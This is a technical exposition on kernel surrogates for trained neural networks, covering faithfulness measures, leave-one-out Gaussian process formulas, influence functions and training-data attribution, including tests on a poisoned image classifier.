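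The exact representation requires the weights from every training step. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images takes about 78,000 steps. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so storing all the checkpoints would take roughly 3.5 terabytes, and a prediction for one new image would require its gradient along every step. The representation's use is to divide a prediction into contributions from individual training items. It doesn't make the network simpler, because it contains the whole training run.

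*Gradient Kernel Regression* (Calder, 2021) proposed the gradient kernel at one set of weights as a practical tool. This kernel is easier to compute but has no such guarantee. Engel and colleagues cite the path-kernel results to motivate using the kernel of the finished network. But a result about a sum over training does not imply that the last term is enough, and that term usually contributes little, because the loss derivatives are close to zero once the network has fitted its data. If regression with the final kernel reproduces a network well, the features that training produced are sufficient to rebuild the function, and only a comparison of the two models' outputs can establish that.

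## Testing whether the surrogate behaves like the network

Test accuracy is the easiest way to compare a surrogate with its network, and Mohamadi and colleagues relied partly on it to evaluate the pseudo-NTK. But two equally accurate models can make mistakes on different inputs. The table gives three models' confidence in the correct answer on ten items with two possible answers, so a value below 0.5 is a mistake.

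| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Surrogate A | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Surrogate B | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The network and both surrogates have an accuracy of 80 per cent. Surrogate A gives the same answer as the network on every item, while B does so on only six of the ten. B cannot explain why the network failed on item 10, because B gets that item right.

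If a surrogate and the network differ in accuracy on the same test set, they must give different answers on some inputs. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence that they behave alike, because two models that are both 93 per cent accurate could disagree on up to 14 per cent of the inputs.

### Measures of faithfulness

Engel and colleagues used three measures. The main one is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, computed from each model's confidence in the correct class. A pair of test items is concordant if both models are more confident about the same item of the two, and discordant if they are not. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs,

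$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d}.$$

Ten items make 45 pairs. Surrogate A has 3 discordant pairs, so $\tau = 0.87$. Surrogate B has 21, so $\tau = 0.07$.

Another measure, the accuracy difference, is the surrogate's test accuracy minus the network's. It is zero for both surrogates. The last measure, the rate of shared misclassifications, is the number of items on which the surrogate and the network choose the same wrong class, divided by the number on which at least one of them is wrong. It is 2/2 for A and 0/4 for B.

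Kendall's $\tau$ depends only on the order of the confidences. A surrogate that halved all of the network's confidences would have a $\tau$ of 1 but get every confidence wrong. Engel and colleagues accept this because a $\tau$ of 1 means that some one-to-one function converts the surrogate's confidences into the network's. They fitted linear and S-shaped functions of this kind on half of the test data and checked them on the other half. However, a $\tau$ of 0.8 does not guarantee that such a function exists. Kendall's $\tau$ also uses only one number per item, so it does not measure how a ten-class network divides its remaining confidence among the nine wrong classes. And since an accurate network gives most items a confidence near 1, many of the compared pairs have values like 0.9998 and 0.9999, whose order hardly matters.

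The rate of shared misclassifications accounts for which wrong class each model predicts, but not for its confidence. For an accurate network, the rate is also calculated from few items.

It is not obvious what value of $\tau$ counts as high. Engel and colleagues imagine two independent models that are almost always right on a balanced two-class task, with outputs close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for the other. The Pearson correlation between their outputs is nearly 1, although the models have nothing in common except being right. Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.5, because half of all pairs contain one item from each class and both models order those correctly. For confidence in the correct class, independent models would have a $\tau$ near 0, but real networks tend to do worse on the same images. A better baseline is therefore the $\tau$ between two networks trained from different seeds. If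 that is 0.7, a surrogate with a $\tau$ of 0.75 has captured little that is specific to the network it approximates. Engel and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of several tasks, but their tables do not include this comparison.

The proportion of items on which two models give the same label needs a baseline too. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, divided the rate of disagreement by the rate that would result if the models made their mistakes independently,

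$$Z = p(1-p') + p'(1-p) + pp'\,\frac{K-2}{K-1},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates and $K$ is the number of classes. Two independent ten-class models with 7 per cent errors agree on 86 per cent of items, which sounds impressive until one computes $Z$. In the ten-item example $Z$ is 0.32, so surrogate B, which disagrees with the network on 0.4 of the items, does worse than chance. Fort and colleagues used this measure to compare networks with each other, but it works just as well for a network and its surrogate.

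### Results for gradient kernels

Engel and colleagues' surrogate is a linear model on kernel features. For each class, the score of an input is a constant plus a weighted sum of its kernel values with all the training items. Kernel ridge regression has the same form, but here the weights minimise the cross-entropy loss. Engel and colleagues trained the surrogate on the network's own training set with the true labels, so its only information about the network comes from the kernel.

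With the trace-NTK, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 over eight combinations of network and dataset. It was lowest for MobileNetV2, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and highest for a small convolutional network that distinguished two kinds of clothing. The surrogate for that convolutional network also had the largest accuracy gap of the eight, at 2.2 percentage points below its network. A fully connected network that distinguished two handwritten digits had almost no accuracy gap, but its $\tau$ was only 0.71. If Engel and colleagues scored these two-class networks by the probability of one fixed class, as the networks' single output suggests, then 0.71 should be compared with 0.5, not 0.

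They compared six kernels for two of the networks. The embedding kernel uses the activities of hidden units from many layers instead of gradients, and the last-layer kernel uses only the activities of units in the final hidden layer.

| Kernel | ResNet18: $\tau$ | Accuracy difference (points) | Shared mistakes | BERT-base: $\tau$ | Accuracy difference (points) | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
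| Trace-NTK | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.81 | +0.1 | 0.67 |
| Trace-NTK, not normalised | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace-NTK | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | +0.1 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
| Last layer | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.91 |

On ResNet18, the trace-NTK and the projected pseudo-NTK have the same accuracy difference, but $\tau$ is 0.776 for the trace-NTK and only 0.407 for the pseudo-NTK. Two models give an image different labels exactly when at least one is wrong and they do not make the same mistake. The published figures therefore imply that ResNet18 and its trace-NTK surrogate disagree on about 2 per cent of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 14 per cent if their mistakes were independent. The pseudo-NTK disagrees with the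 network only slightly more often, so its low $\tau$ must come mostly from how it orders the confidences of images that both models label alike. This matters much more for identifying the images the network is unsure about than for predicting its labels.

On BERT-base, the last-layer kernel has nearly the lowest $\tau$ but the highest rate of shared mistakes. One reason may be that the network's output is a linear function of its final hidden layer. Apart from a constant, the label depends only on the direction of that layer's activity vector, while the confidence also depends on its length. The kernel is normalised, so it keeps the direction and discards the length. This can't fully explain the result, because on ResNet18 the same kernel has an unremarkable 0.73. Engel and colleagues concede that the rate of shared mistakes makes it less clear which kernel is best, and they prefer the trace-NTK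 mainly because of its $\tau$.

Which kernel scores higher also depends on how they fitted the surrogate. When they trained it on the network's outputs instead of the true labels, the trace-NTK's $\tau$ on ResNet18 fell from 0.78 to 0.44, and the projected pseudo-NTK's rose from 0.41 to 0.67. On BERT-base both fell, to 0.50 and 0.43. They suggest that true labels work better because the surrogate and the network are solving the same optimisation problem. Still, it is odd that training a surrogate to imitate the network should make it a worse imitation, which may mean that the optimiser had not found good weights. These scores describe a kernel together with a fitting procedure, so they don't show which kernel is the most faithful in general.

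### Inputs outside the ordinary test set

Engel and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on poisoned data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one target class. The network learned to give the target label to any image with the square. They tested each surrogate on ordinary test images and on the same images with the square added.

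| Kernel | $\tau$, ordinary images | $\tau$, marked images | Accuracy difference, ordinary | Accuracy difference, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-NTK | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Trace-NTK, not normalised | 0.344 | 0.125 | +0.87 | +0.13 |
| Projected trace-NTK | 0.565 | 0.418 | +0.09 | +1.3 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.554 | 0.665 | +0.07 | −1.3 |
| Embedding | 0.430 | 0.261 | −2.73 | −13.98 |
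| Last layer | 0.552 | 0.454 | −3.50 | −81.25 |

Even on ordinary images, the trace-NTK scores 0.643, lower than any of its eight earlier scores. The poisoning may not be the cause, since this network also has a different architecture and has no unpoisoned version for comparison. Comparing the two sets of images avoids this problem because the network stays the same. Adding the square lowers $\tau$ for five of the six kernels but raises it for the projected pseudo-NTK, which then scores higher than the trace-NTK.

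The last-layer kernel surrogate came within 3.5 points of the network's accuracy on ordinary images, but it failed to reproduce the effect of the square on most marked images. Its accuracy on the marked images was 81 points below the network's. That is possible only if the network scored at least 81 per cent on them, so Engel and colleagues evidently counted the target label as correct. The surrogate's $\tau$ on the marked images was still 0.454, so neither $\tau$ alone nor a test on ordinary images would have exposed the failure. The final hidden layer must carry the information about the square, because the network's output is a linear function of that layer. Something in the normalisation or the fitting lost that information.

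Deliberately altered images cause a similar problem. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and built support vector machines, another type of kernel classifier, from the networks' gradient kernels. They searched for small changes to the pixels that would cause mistakes. The kernel classifiers were much more vulnerable than the networks, by an amount that depended on the size of the changes. So a researcher who plans to use a surrogate on corrupted, poisoned or unusual inputs has to measure its faithfulness on such inputs.

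### Where kernel regression and networks diverge

Before Engel and colleagues, most researchers compared networks with their kernels by performance. Fort and colleagues trained networks normally at first, then switched to a linearised version, which amounts to learning with the gradient kernel from that point. For image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel from the first three or four epochs outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. The linearised version matched full training if it took over after 15 to 45 per cent of the training time. Part of this match is expected, because the linearised network starts with what the real one has already learned.

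Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used a stricter version that discards the network's output and keeps only its gradients. They found that test error fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so a larger $\beta$ means that error falls faster with more data. On images of dogs and horses, $\beta$ was 0.307 for a convolutional network, 0.213 for its infinite-width tangent kernel and 0.185 for its gradient kernel at initialisation. Ten times as much data therefore halves the network's error but divides the error of the gradient kernel at initialisation by only about 1.5.

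The final kernel did much better when the network and the regression used the same number of images. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on $n$ images and fitted its final kernel to $n$ images, and the kernel's accuracy was very close to the network's, even if the second set of images was new. But when they kept the kernel of a network trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images and varied only the data for the regression, $\beta$ was about 0.10. So a final kernel may be a good surrogate for the network it came from, but it cannot show what the same architecture would have learned from more data, because it lacks the features that the extra data would have produced.

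Vyas and colleagues argued for comparing how quickly models improve with more data, rather than how much they differ at one dataset size, because which model looks better can depend on that size. That is reasonable for their question of whether kernel theory explains why networks generalise. But explaining one trained network requires comparing it with its surrogate on individual inputs.

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, added a layer to a network and updated its tangent kernel to match. The errors of the network and the kernel regression did not change in the same way. A GP kernel that does not account for training also gave errors very close to those of the tangent kernel. They concluded that the theoretical equivalence between the network and the kernel regression does not hold well in practice. The mismatch between the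 network's and the regression's errors is stronger evidence for this than the similarity between the two kernels' errors, since kernels with equal errors can still make different predictions.

A kernel can also differ from its network by being more accurate. In Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, regression with the final kernel had a lower error than the trained network in every simulation with ten input variables. Across 121 classification datasets, the final kernels averaged 85.1 per cent accuracy and the networks 79.4. The second comparison is biased towards the kernels, because the paper reports each kernel's best test accuracy over a grid of settings. Higher accuracy is welcome for prediction, but a surrogate that corrects the network's mistakes fails to copy it on the inputs that most need explaining. It would be better to choose the ridge penalty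 by agreement with the network on validation inputs, since the penalty that gives the highest accuracy may not give the closest agreement.

The superconductor regression of Kaplan and colleagues likewise shows that the surrogate matches the network's accuracy, but not whether their predictions agree for individual compounds. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), a particle-physics paper from the same month, describes a more direct test. It uses GPs whose mean is a network's output and whose kernel is its gradient kernel, taken at initialisation and after 100 and 5,000 epochs. Conditioning each GP on the data gives predictions and uncertainties that can be compared with those of fully trained networks. The kernels from trained networks reproduced only some of the networks' behaviour.

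### Testing a fitted kernel

A kernel fitted to predictions describes a family of networks rather than a single network. A researcher can test it by fitting the kernel to some of the predictions and computing the density the GP assigns to the rest. The meaning of the result depends on which predictions the researcher held out.

Holding back networks tests whether the kernel describes the whole family of networks or only the seeds used to fit it. This test is easy to pass if all the networks learned nearly the same function from the same data. Holding back datasets is a harder test, because the kernel must then suit networks trained on target functions not used in the fit. Holding back inputs tests whether the GP captures the shape of the functions. The researcher conditions the GP on a network's predictions at some inputs and scores the GP's predictions at others.

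The smooth three-point kernel from the section on fitting gives neighbouring inputs a covariance of 0.5 and the two end points a covariance of 0. If a held-out network outputs 1 at both ends, the GP predicts 1 in the middle, with a variance of 0.5. If the network's middle output is 0.9, that output has a log density of −0.58 under the GP, compared with −1.32 under a baseline that ignores the neighbours and always predicts 0 with variance 1. If the middle output is −0.6, the log density is −3.13 under the GP and −1.10 under the baseline. The kernel has captured something about the networks only if the GP's log density is higher than the baseline's on average over many such cases.

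That baseline is easy to beat. A harder one uses the mean and variance, at each input, of the predictions from the networks used to fit the GP. For networks trained on a single dataset, a zero-mean GP may well do worse than this baseline on held-out networks, because its kernel does not encode where the functions are high or low. Another useful baseline is a kernel fitted to the true labels. If it predicts held-out networks as well as the kernel fitted to the networks, the latter may describe only the data and nothing specific to the networks. The average error and the proportion of outputs within the GP's 95 per cent intervals are also worth reporting, since jitter and misjudged variances can dominate a density score.

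Li and colleagues did only some of this in 2023. Besides comparing samples by eye, they scored sine and ReLU networks under each other's kernels, which is close to a density test with another family's kernel as the baseline. They also removed a training point and compared the GP's predictions with those of retrained networks, and correlated properties of the kernels with the networks' generalisation gap and test error. Success at these tasks is evidence that the kernels are useful for them, but a kernel could rank architectures correctly and still predict individual outputs badly. In the main text, they don't compare the GP's predictive densities with simple baselines on held-out networks, datasets or inputs. Testing on held-out networks would take very little extra work, since anyone with an ensemble of 50 networks can fit the kernel to 40 of them and score the other ten.

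## Finding influential training points

A network's behaviour comes from its training data, so one way to explain a prediction is to find the training items behind it. The standard definition of influence is counterfactual. Train the network again without item $i$, and the item's influence on the prediction at an input $x_*$ is

$$f_{-i}(x_*) - f(x_*),$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the retrained network.

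Measuring influence this way takes at least one training run per item. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if a run takes an hour, ranking all of them takes almost six years on one machine. Random variation between runs makes the problem worse. Suppose a network's confidence about some test image varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one training image changes it by 0.001. To measure that change with a standard error half its size, a researcher would need to average 20,000 networks trained with the image and 20,000 trained without it. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where retraining has a large random effect on the final policy and removing a single record of experience often has a negligible one.

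Where one measures influence also matters. An item's effect on the prediction at its own input shows whether the rest of the data would have predicted its label. If not, the item is unusual or mislabelled. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, flipped the labels of a tenth of the emails used to train a spam filter. They found the flipped labels sooner by first checking the emails with the highest estimated influence on themselves than by first checking those with the highest training loss.

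A training item's effect on the model's output for other inputs helps to explain particular predictions. In another experiment, Koh and Liang removed all but four of the children from a set of 20,000 hospital records. Three of those four had been readmitted. A model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children had 30 to 40 times the calculated influence of the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have singled out the children, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children. Both experiments used logistic regression, which is much easier to analyse than a deep network.

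### Removing a point from a GP

In a GP with a fixed kernel, one matrix inverse gives the exact effect of removing any training point. Let $A = K + \sigma^2 I$ be the Gram matrix with noise included, take the prior mean as zero, and put point $i$ first:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a_{ii} & a^\top \\ a & A_{-i} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $a_{ii} = k(x_i,x_i)+\sigma^2$, the vector $a$ holds the covariances between point $i$ and the others, and $A_{-i}$ is the matrix without point $i$. By the standard formula for the inverse of a block matrix, the first diagonal entry of $A^{-1}$ is

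$$[A^{-1}]_{ii} = \frac{1}{a_{ii} - a^\top A_{-i}^{-1} a}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the observation $y_i$ given all the other observations. The rest of the first row of $A^{-1}$ is $-[A^{-1}]_{ii}\,a^\top A_{-i}^{-1}$. Multiplying the whole row by $y$ therefore gives

$$[A^{-1}y]_i = [A^{-1}]_{ii}\,\big(y_i - a^\top A_{-i}^{-1}y_{-i}\big),$$

and the last term in the brackets is the GP's prediction for $y_i$ from the other points. Rearranging gives the leave-one-out (LOO) mean and variance:

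$$\mu_i = y_i - \frac{[A^{-1}y]_i}{[A^{-1}]_{ii}}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{1}{[A^{-1}]_{ii}} .$$

The variance $s_i^2$ includes observation noise, so the function's variance is $s_i^2-\sigma^2$. Olivier Dubrule published formulas of this kind in 1983. With 2,000 training points, they replace 2,000 matrix inversions with one.

The effect on other inputs needs only one more step. The GP's prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, $f(x_*) = \sum_j h_j(x_*)\,y_j$, where the weights are $h(x_*) = A^{-1}k_*$. Suppose we keep point $i$ but change its target to $\mu_i$, the value that the other points already predict. An observation that matches its prediction doesn't move the posterior mean, so this has the same effect on the mean as removing the point. Only one target has changed, so

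$$f_{-i}(x_*) - f(x_*) = -\,h_i(x_*)\,(y_i - \mu_i).$$

A point therefore has a large influence at $x_*$ if the other data predict its target badly and the prediction at $x_*$ gives that target a large weight.

This example reuses the smooth three-point kernel from the section on fitting, with training targets (0, 1, 0) and no noise. With all three points present, the prediction at input 0.5 is 0.5. The last column gives the change in that prediction.

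| Input | Target | LOO mean | LOO variance | Log density of target | Change at 0.5 after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.05 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.57 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.05 | 0 |

Removing the middle point moves the prediction at 0.5 from 0.5 to 0. The two end points have the same log density, but removing one changes this prediction by a third and removing the other has no effect. So we can't find which points matter for a given prediction by ranking them on how badly the others predict them.

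Assuming noise brings the scores closer together. With $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the log densities are −1.11 for the end points and −1.42 for the middle one, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.52 to 0.32.

### The test by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues used the LOO log density as a measure of influence for neural networks: the lower the density of a point's target, the more influential the point. They trained ten networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on a one-dimensional target,

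$$f(x) = \sin\!\big(30(x-0.95)^4\big)\cos\!\big(2(x-0.95)\big) + (x-0.95)/2 .$$

The networks' first layer computed Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the input that help a network learn high frequencies. The researchers fitted a ten-component spectral mixture kernel to the trained networks' predictions at 300 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 3, and used it to compute the LOO log densities. Then they removed training points, retrained the networks, and recorded how much each network's prediction at the missing input changed.

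The score and the actual change had a positive Spearman (rank) correlation at each level of jitter. For some of the most influential points, the GP's predictions after the removal also resembled those of the retrained networks. Li and colleagues call the method amortised influence estimation because they fitted the kernel once and then scored every point with little extra computation.

A positive rank correlation is a modest result on this target. The function oscillates quickly on the left and slowly on the right, so almost any method will predict points on the left less accurately from their neighbours. The distance of each point from a straight line through its two neighbours might also correlate with the retraining error, but the main text has no baseline of this kind. The test also measures the change only at the missing point's own input.

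The LOO residual $y_i-\mu_i$ would also be easier to compare with the change in the network's prediction than the log density is, because it is in the same units. If a point's target differs from its LOO mean by 1, its log density is −1.57 when the LOO variance is 0.5 and −48.6 when the variance is 0.01. Without noise, removing the point changes the GP's own prediction there by 1 in both cases.

#### Boundaries and neighbours

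The GP overestimated the influence of the leftmost training points at every jitter level. Li and colleagues relate this to an observation in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (Ginsbourger and Schärer, 2021). Ginsbourger and Schärer fitted a Matérn-5/2 GP to ten evenly spaced points on a nearly identical function and found a large LOO residual at the right end, although the full GP had no substantial error there.

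A left-out point at the edge of the data has neighbours on only one side, so the GP must extrapolate to it. If the GP has a zero prior mean and a decaying kernel, its prediction drifts back towards zero away from the data. In the three-point example with targets (1, 1, 1), the LOO mean is exactly 1 at the middle point but only 0.33 at the ends. A network that had learned the constant 1 from the other two points would probably still predict about 1 at an end point, so the GP would greatly overstate that point's influence.

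Another reason in this experiment may be the Fourier features, which had frequencies from 1 to 4. If these are whole numbers of cycles per unit of input, as in the common version of this layer, the networks compute the same output at 0 and 1 and have no left boundary at 0. The target is about −0.27 at 0 and 0.03 at 1, so no such network could fit both values. The GP's score would then penalise a target that the networks had never matched, and removing that point would change their predictions less than the score implied. Plotting the networks' functions from 0 to 3 would show whether they repeat.

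Points that lie close together cause the opposite error. Ginsbourger and Schärer replaced each of their ten points with a pair of points at most 0.002 apart. The LOO errors then almost vanished, because the model could predict each point nearly perfectly from its partner, while the true errors elsewhere stayed large. Removing one of two duplicates changes very little, so an influence of zero is correct for each point individually, but the pair may still matter.

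LOO residuals are also correlated with each other. Ginsbourger and Schärer derive the correlation between those of points $i$ and $j$ as

$$\frac{[A^{-1}]_{ij}}{\sqrt{[A^{-1}]_{ii}[A^{-1}]_{jj}}},$$

which for neighbouring points in the three-point example is −0.58. One unusual target can therefore produce several large residuals with alternating signs, as the spike in (0, 1, 0) does with residuals of −0.67, 1 and −0.67. If a list of influential points contains a run of neighbours, some may be there only because of the odd one among them.

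#### The fixed kernel

The LOO formulas hold the kernel fixed. Li and colleagues fitted it to networks trained on all the points, so it still contains information from the point that the GP leaves out. If a few points are the only evidence of a high frequency, networks trained without them might stop oscillating there, and a kernel fitted to those networks would have a longer lengthscale. The LOO score does not include this effect.

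With many training points and few kernel parameters, removing one point usually changes the fitted kernel very little. The exceptions are points from which the network learns something it can't learn from the others, and these are often the ones a researcher most wants to find. Retraining without a few of the highest-ranked points and refitting the kernel would be worthwhile.

### From influence functions to a gradient kernel

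Koh and Liang estimate the effect of removal from the trained weights alone, using a tool from robust statistics called the influence function. Instead of deleting an item, they ask how the trained weights would respond to a tiny change in how much the item counts. Suppose that the trained weights $\theta^*$ minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_j \big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

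and multiply item $i$'s loss $\ell_i$ by $1+\epsilon$. At the minimum, the gradient of the new total must still be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Removing the item means setting $\epsilon=-1$. Since $\nabla\ell_i = (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\phi(x_i)$, where $\phi$ is the gradient of the output, the prediction at $x_*$ changes by approximately

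$$-\,\phi(x_*)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big).$$

The Hessian has one row per weight, so a large network's Hessian is too big to invert. Kaplan and colleagues simplify it for squared loss. The exact Hessian is

$$H = \sum_j\phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top + \sum_j\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\nabla^2 f(x_j) + \lambda I ,$$

and the Gauss-Newton approximation drops the middle sum, which contains the second derivatives of the network. A matrix identity then turns the estimate into

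$$f_{-i}(x_*) - f(x_*) \approx -\,h_i(x_*)\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big), \qquad h(x_*) = (K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_* ,$$

where $K$ is now the Gram matrix of the gradient kernel. (In Kaplan and colleagues' intermediate formula for squared loss, both gradients have the index of the training item. One of them should belong to the other input.)

This is the exact GP formula with $\sigma^2=\lambda$, except that it has the training residual, $y_i-f(x_i)$, in place of the LOO residual, $y_i-\mu_i$. In kernel regression, the training residual equals the LOO residual multiplied by $\lambda[A^{-1}]_{ii}$, a factor between 0 and 1, so the influence function underestimates every nonzero effect of removing a point. The table shows the size of the underestimate for the middle of the three points.

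| Noise variance or penalty | True change at 0.5 | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

As the model fits its training data more closely, the true effect in this example grows while the estimate goes to zero. In a kernel regression, dividing the estimate by $\lambda[A^{-1}]_{ii}$ corrects it exactly. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) finds that a rescaled version is accurate in models with more parameters than data, where ordinary influence functions perform poorly. The ranking of the estimates may be less distorted than their sizes, because a small penalty shrinks them all together.

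#### When the reduction holds

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the penalised loss, and that $H$ is positive definite there. It also assumes that removing a whole item is a small enough change for a derivative to describe it. The Gauss-Newton step requires either training residuals close to zero or a network that is nearly linear in its weights. However, residuals close to zero also make the estimate too small. The formula is for squared loss, and other losses give each item an additional weight that depends on the curvature of its loss.

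Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. If the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, Koh and Liang add a constant, called damping, to its diagonal, which acts like an extra weight penalty. They tested this on a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on handwritten digits, that had not converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified image, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

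That result comes from favourable conditions. The network was tiny, and retraining started from the trained weights and ran for only 30,000 steps, so it probably stayed near the same solution. Retraining from new random weights would have added variation that no formula based on one set of weights could predict. Choosing the images with the most extreme estimates also tends to raise correlations.

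### Attribution as weighted similarity

Engel and colleagues divide a prediction among the training items instead of estimating what would happen without them. They define the contribution of training item $i$ to their surrogate's score for class $c$ at input $x$ as

$$A_i^c(x) = W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i) + \frac{b_c}{N},$$

where $W_{c,i}$ is the fitted weight, $\kappa$ is the kernel and $b_c$ is the surrogate's constant for that class, shared equally among the $N$ items. The contributions add up exactly to the score. If the surrogate is faithful, they account for the network's score as well.

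Plots of these contributions for CIFAR-10 images never showed a few training images dominating. The average contribution of each class lay well inside the bulk of that class's distribution, so thousands of small contributions determined the result. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing a user only the five most important training images can be misleading. They think the normalisation of their kernel causes some of this spread, because kernels without it distribute the contributions differently. The network is the same in each case, so the spread depends partly on the choice of kernel.

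#### Tracing poisoned images

The poisoned network from the previous section, trained with a yellow square on a tenth of its images, provides a test with a known answer. For each test image, Engel and colleagues used a kernel to find the five most similar training images, and flagged the test image if at least three of them were poisoned. With the trace-NTK, this rule flagged every image that had the square (100 per cent recall), and almost every image it flagged had the square (99.99 per cent precision). The other gradient kernels and the embedding kernel did about as well. The last-layer kernel failed, with a published precision of 1.65 per cent and a recall of 50.61 per cent.

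Those last two figures can't both be right as labelled. There were 10,000 test images with the square and 10,000 without, so a recall of 50.61 per cent means 5,061 correct flags. Even if the rule had also flagged every ordinary image, precision would be about 34 per cent, well above the reported 1.65 per cent. The figures make sense if they were swapped, because flagging 165 marked and 161 ordinary images gives a recall of 1.65 per cent and a precision of 50.61 per cent. Five training images picked at random would trigger the rule about 0.9 per cent of the time. If the figures were swapped, the rule using the last-layer kernel flagged few images, and flagged marked and ordinary ones at nearly the same rate.

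The other kernels succeed, but only on a narrow test. Applying the rule requires knowing which training images are poisoned, and all of those images contain the same conspicuous square, which a comparison of raw pixels might also detect. The rule also ignores the fitted weights $W$, so it tests the kernel's measure of similarity, not the attribution formula.

#### Why similarity is not the effect of removal

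About 5,000 training images contained the square, and each is very similar to a test image with the square. Removing any one of them would hardly change the network's response to the square, because the network would learn the same response from the others. The three-point example shows how much similarity, attribution and the effect of removal can differ for a single prediction. Its attribution column uses the GP's own weights, $[A^{-1}y]_i$, in place of $W$, and there is no constant term.

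| Training input | Kernel value with 0.5 | Contribution to the prediction | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.5, as they should. The points at 0 and 1 are equally similar to the new input but have opposite effects. Attribution divides up the existing fit, so it doesn't necessarily show what would happen if a point were removed and the model refitted. The point at 2 contributes −0.25, but removing it leaves the prediction unchanged because the weights on the other two points adjust to compensate.

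Koh and Liang found the same gap in a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Its pixel inputs are never negative, so the inner product of any two images is at least zero. If influence depended only on inner products and labels, every training image of a 7 would help the model recognise a 7. When Koh and Liang included the inverse Hessian, they found that many of these images were harmful. Training loss also mattered, since removing an image that the model already classified with confidence made little difference.

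The same caution applies to the map of superconductors from Kaplan and colleagues, which uses kernel distances as a label-independent stand-in for influence. These distances omit both the residual and the inverse matrix. Two compounds close together on the map are similar under the network's kernel, but removing one from the training set might not change the prediction for the other.

### Tests against retraining in 2025 and 2026

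In the most careful recent test on language models, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. They then removed, all at once, every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact, and trained again. If only the original model got a test sentence right, the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. They computed influence scores for the original model and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from the removed set.

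They compared three scores: GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC. GradSim is the cosine similarity between compressed gradients of the loss at two sentences, so it is a normalised gradient kernel without an inverse Hessian. TrackStar and K-FAC each add a different approximation of the inverse Hessian. GradSim was consistently the weakest, K-FAC was best for all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar was best for facts.

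Even the best results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten came from the removed set. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30 per cent, while BM25, a standard word-matching method, reached 100 per cent. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

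Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn the reflexive, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the misses for grammar were related in similar ways. A hit doesn't prove that a sentence influenced the model individually either, since removing that one sentence might have changed nothing. The study used one seed per model size. It also scaled all gradients to unit length, which gave very short sentences too much weight.

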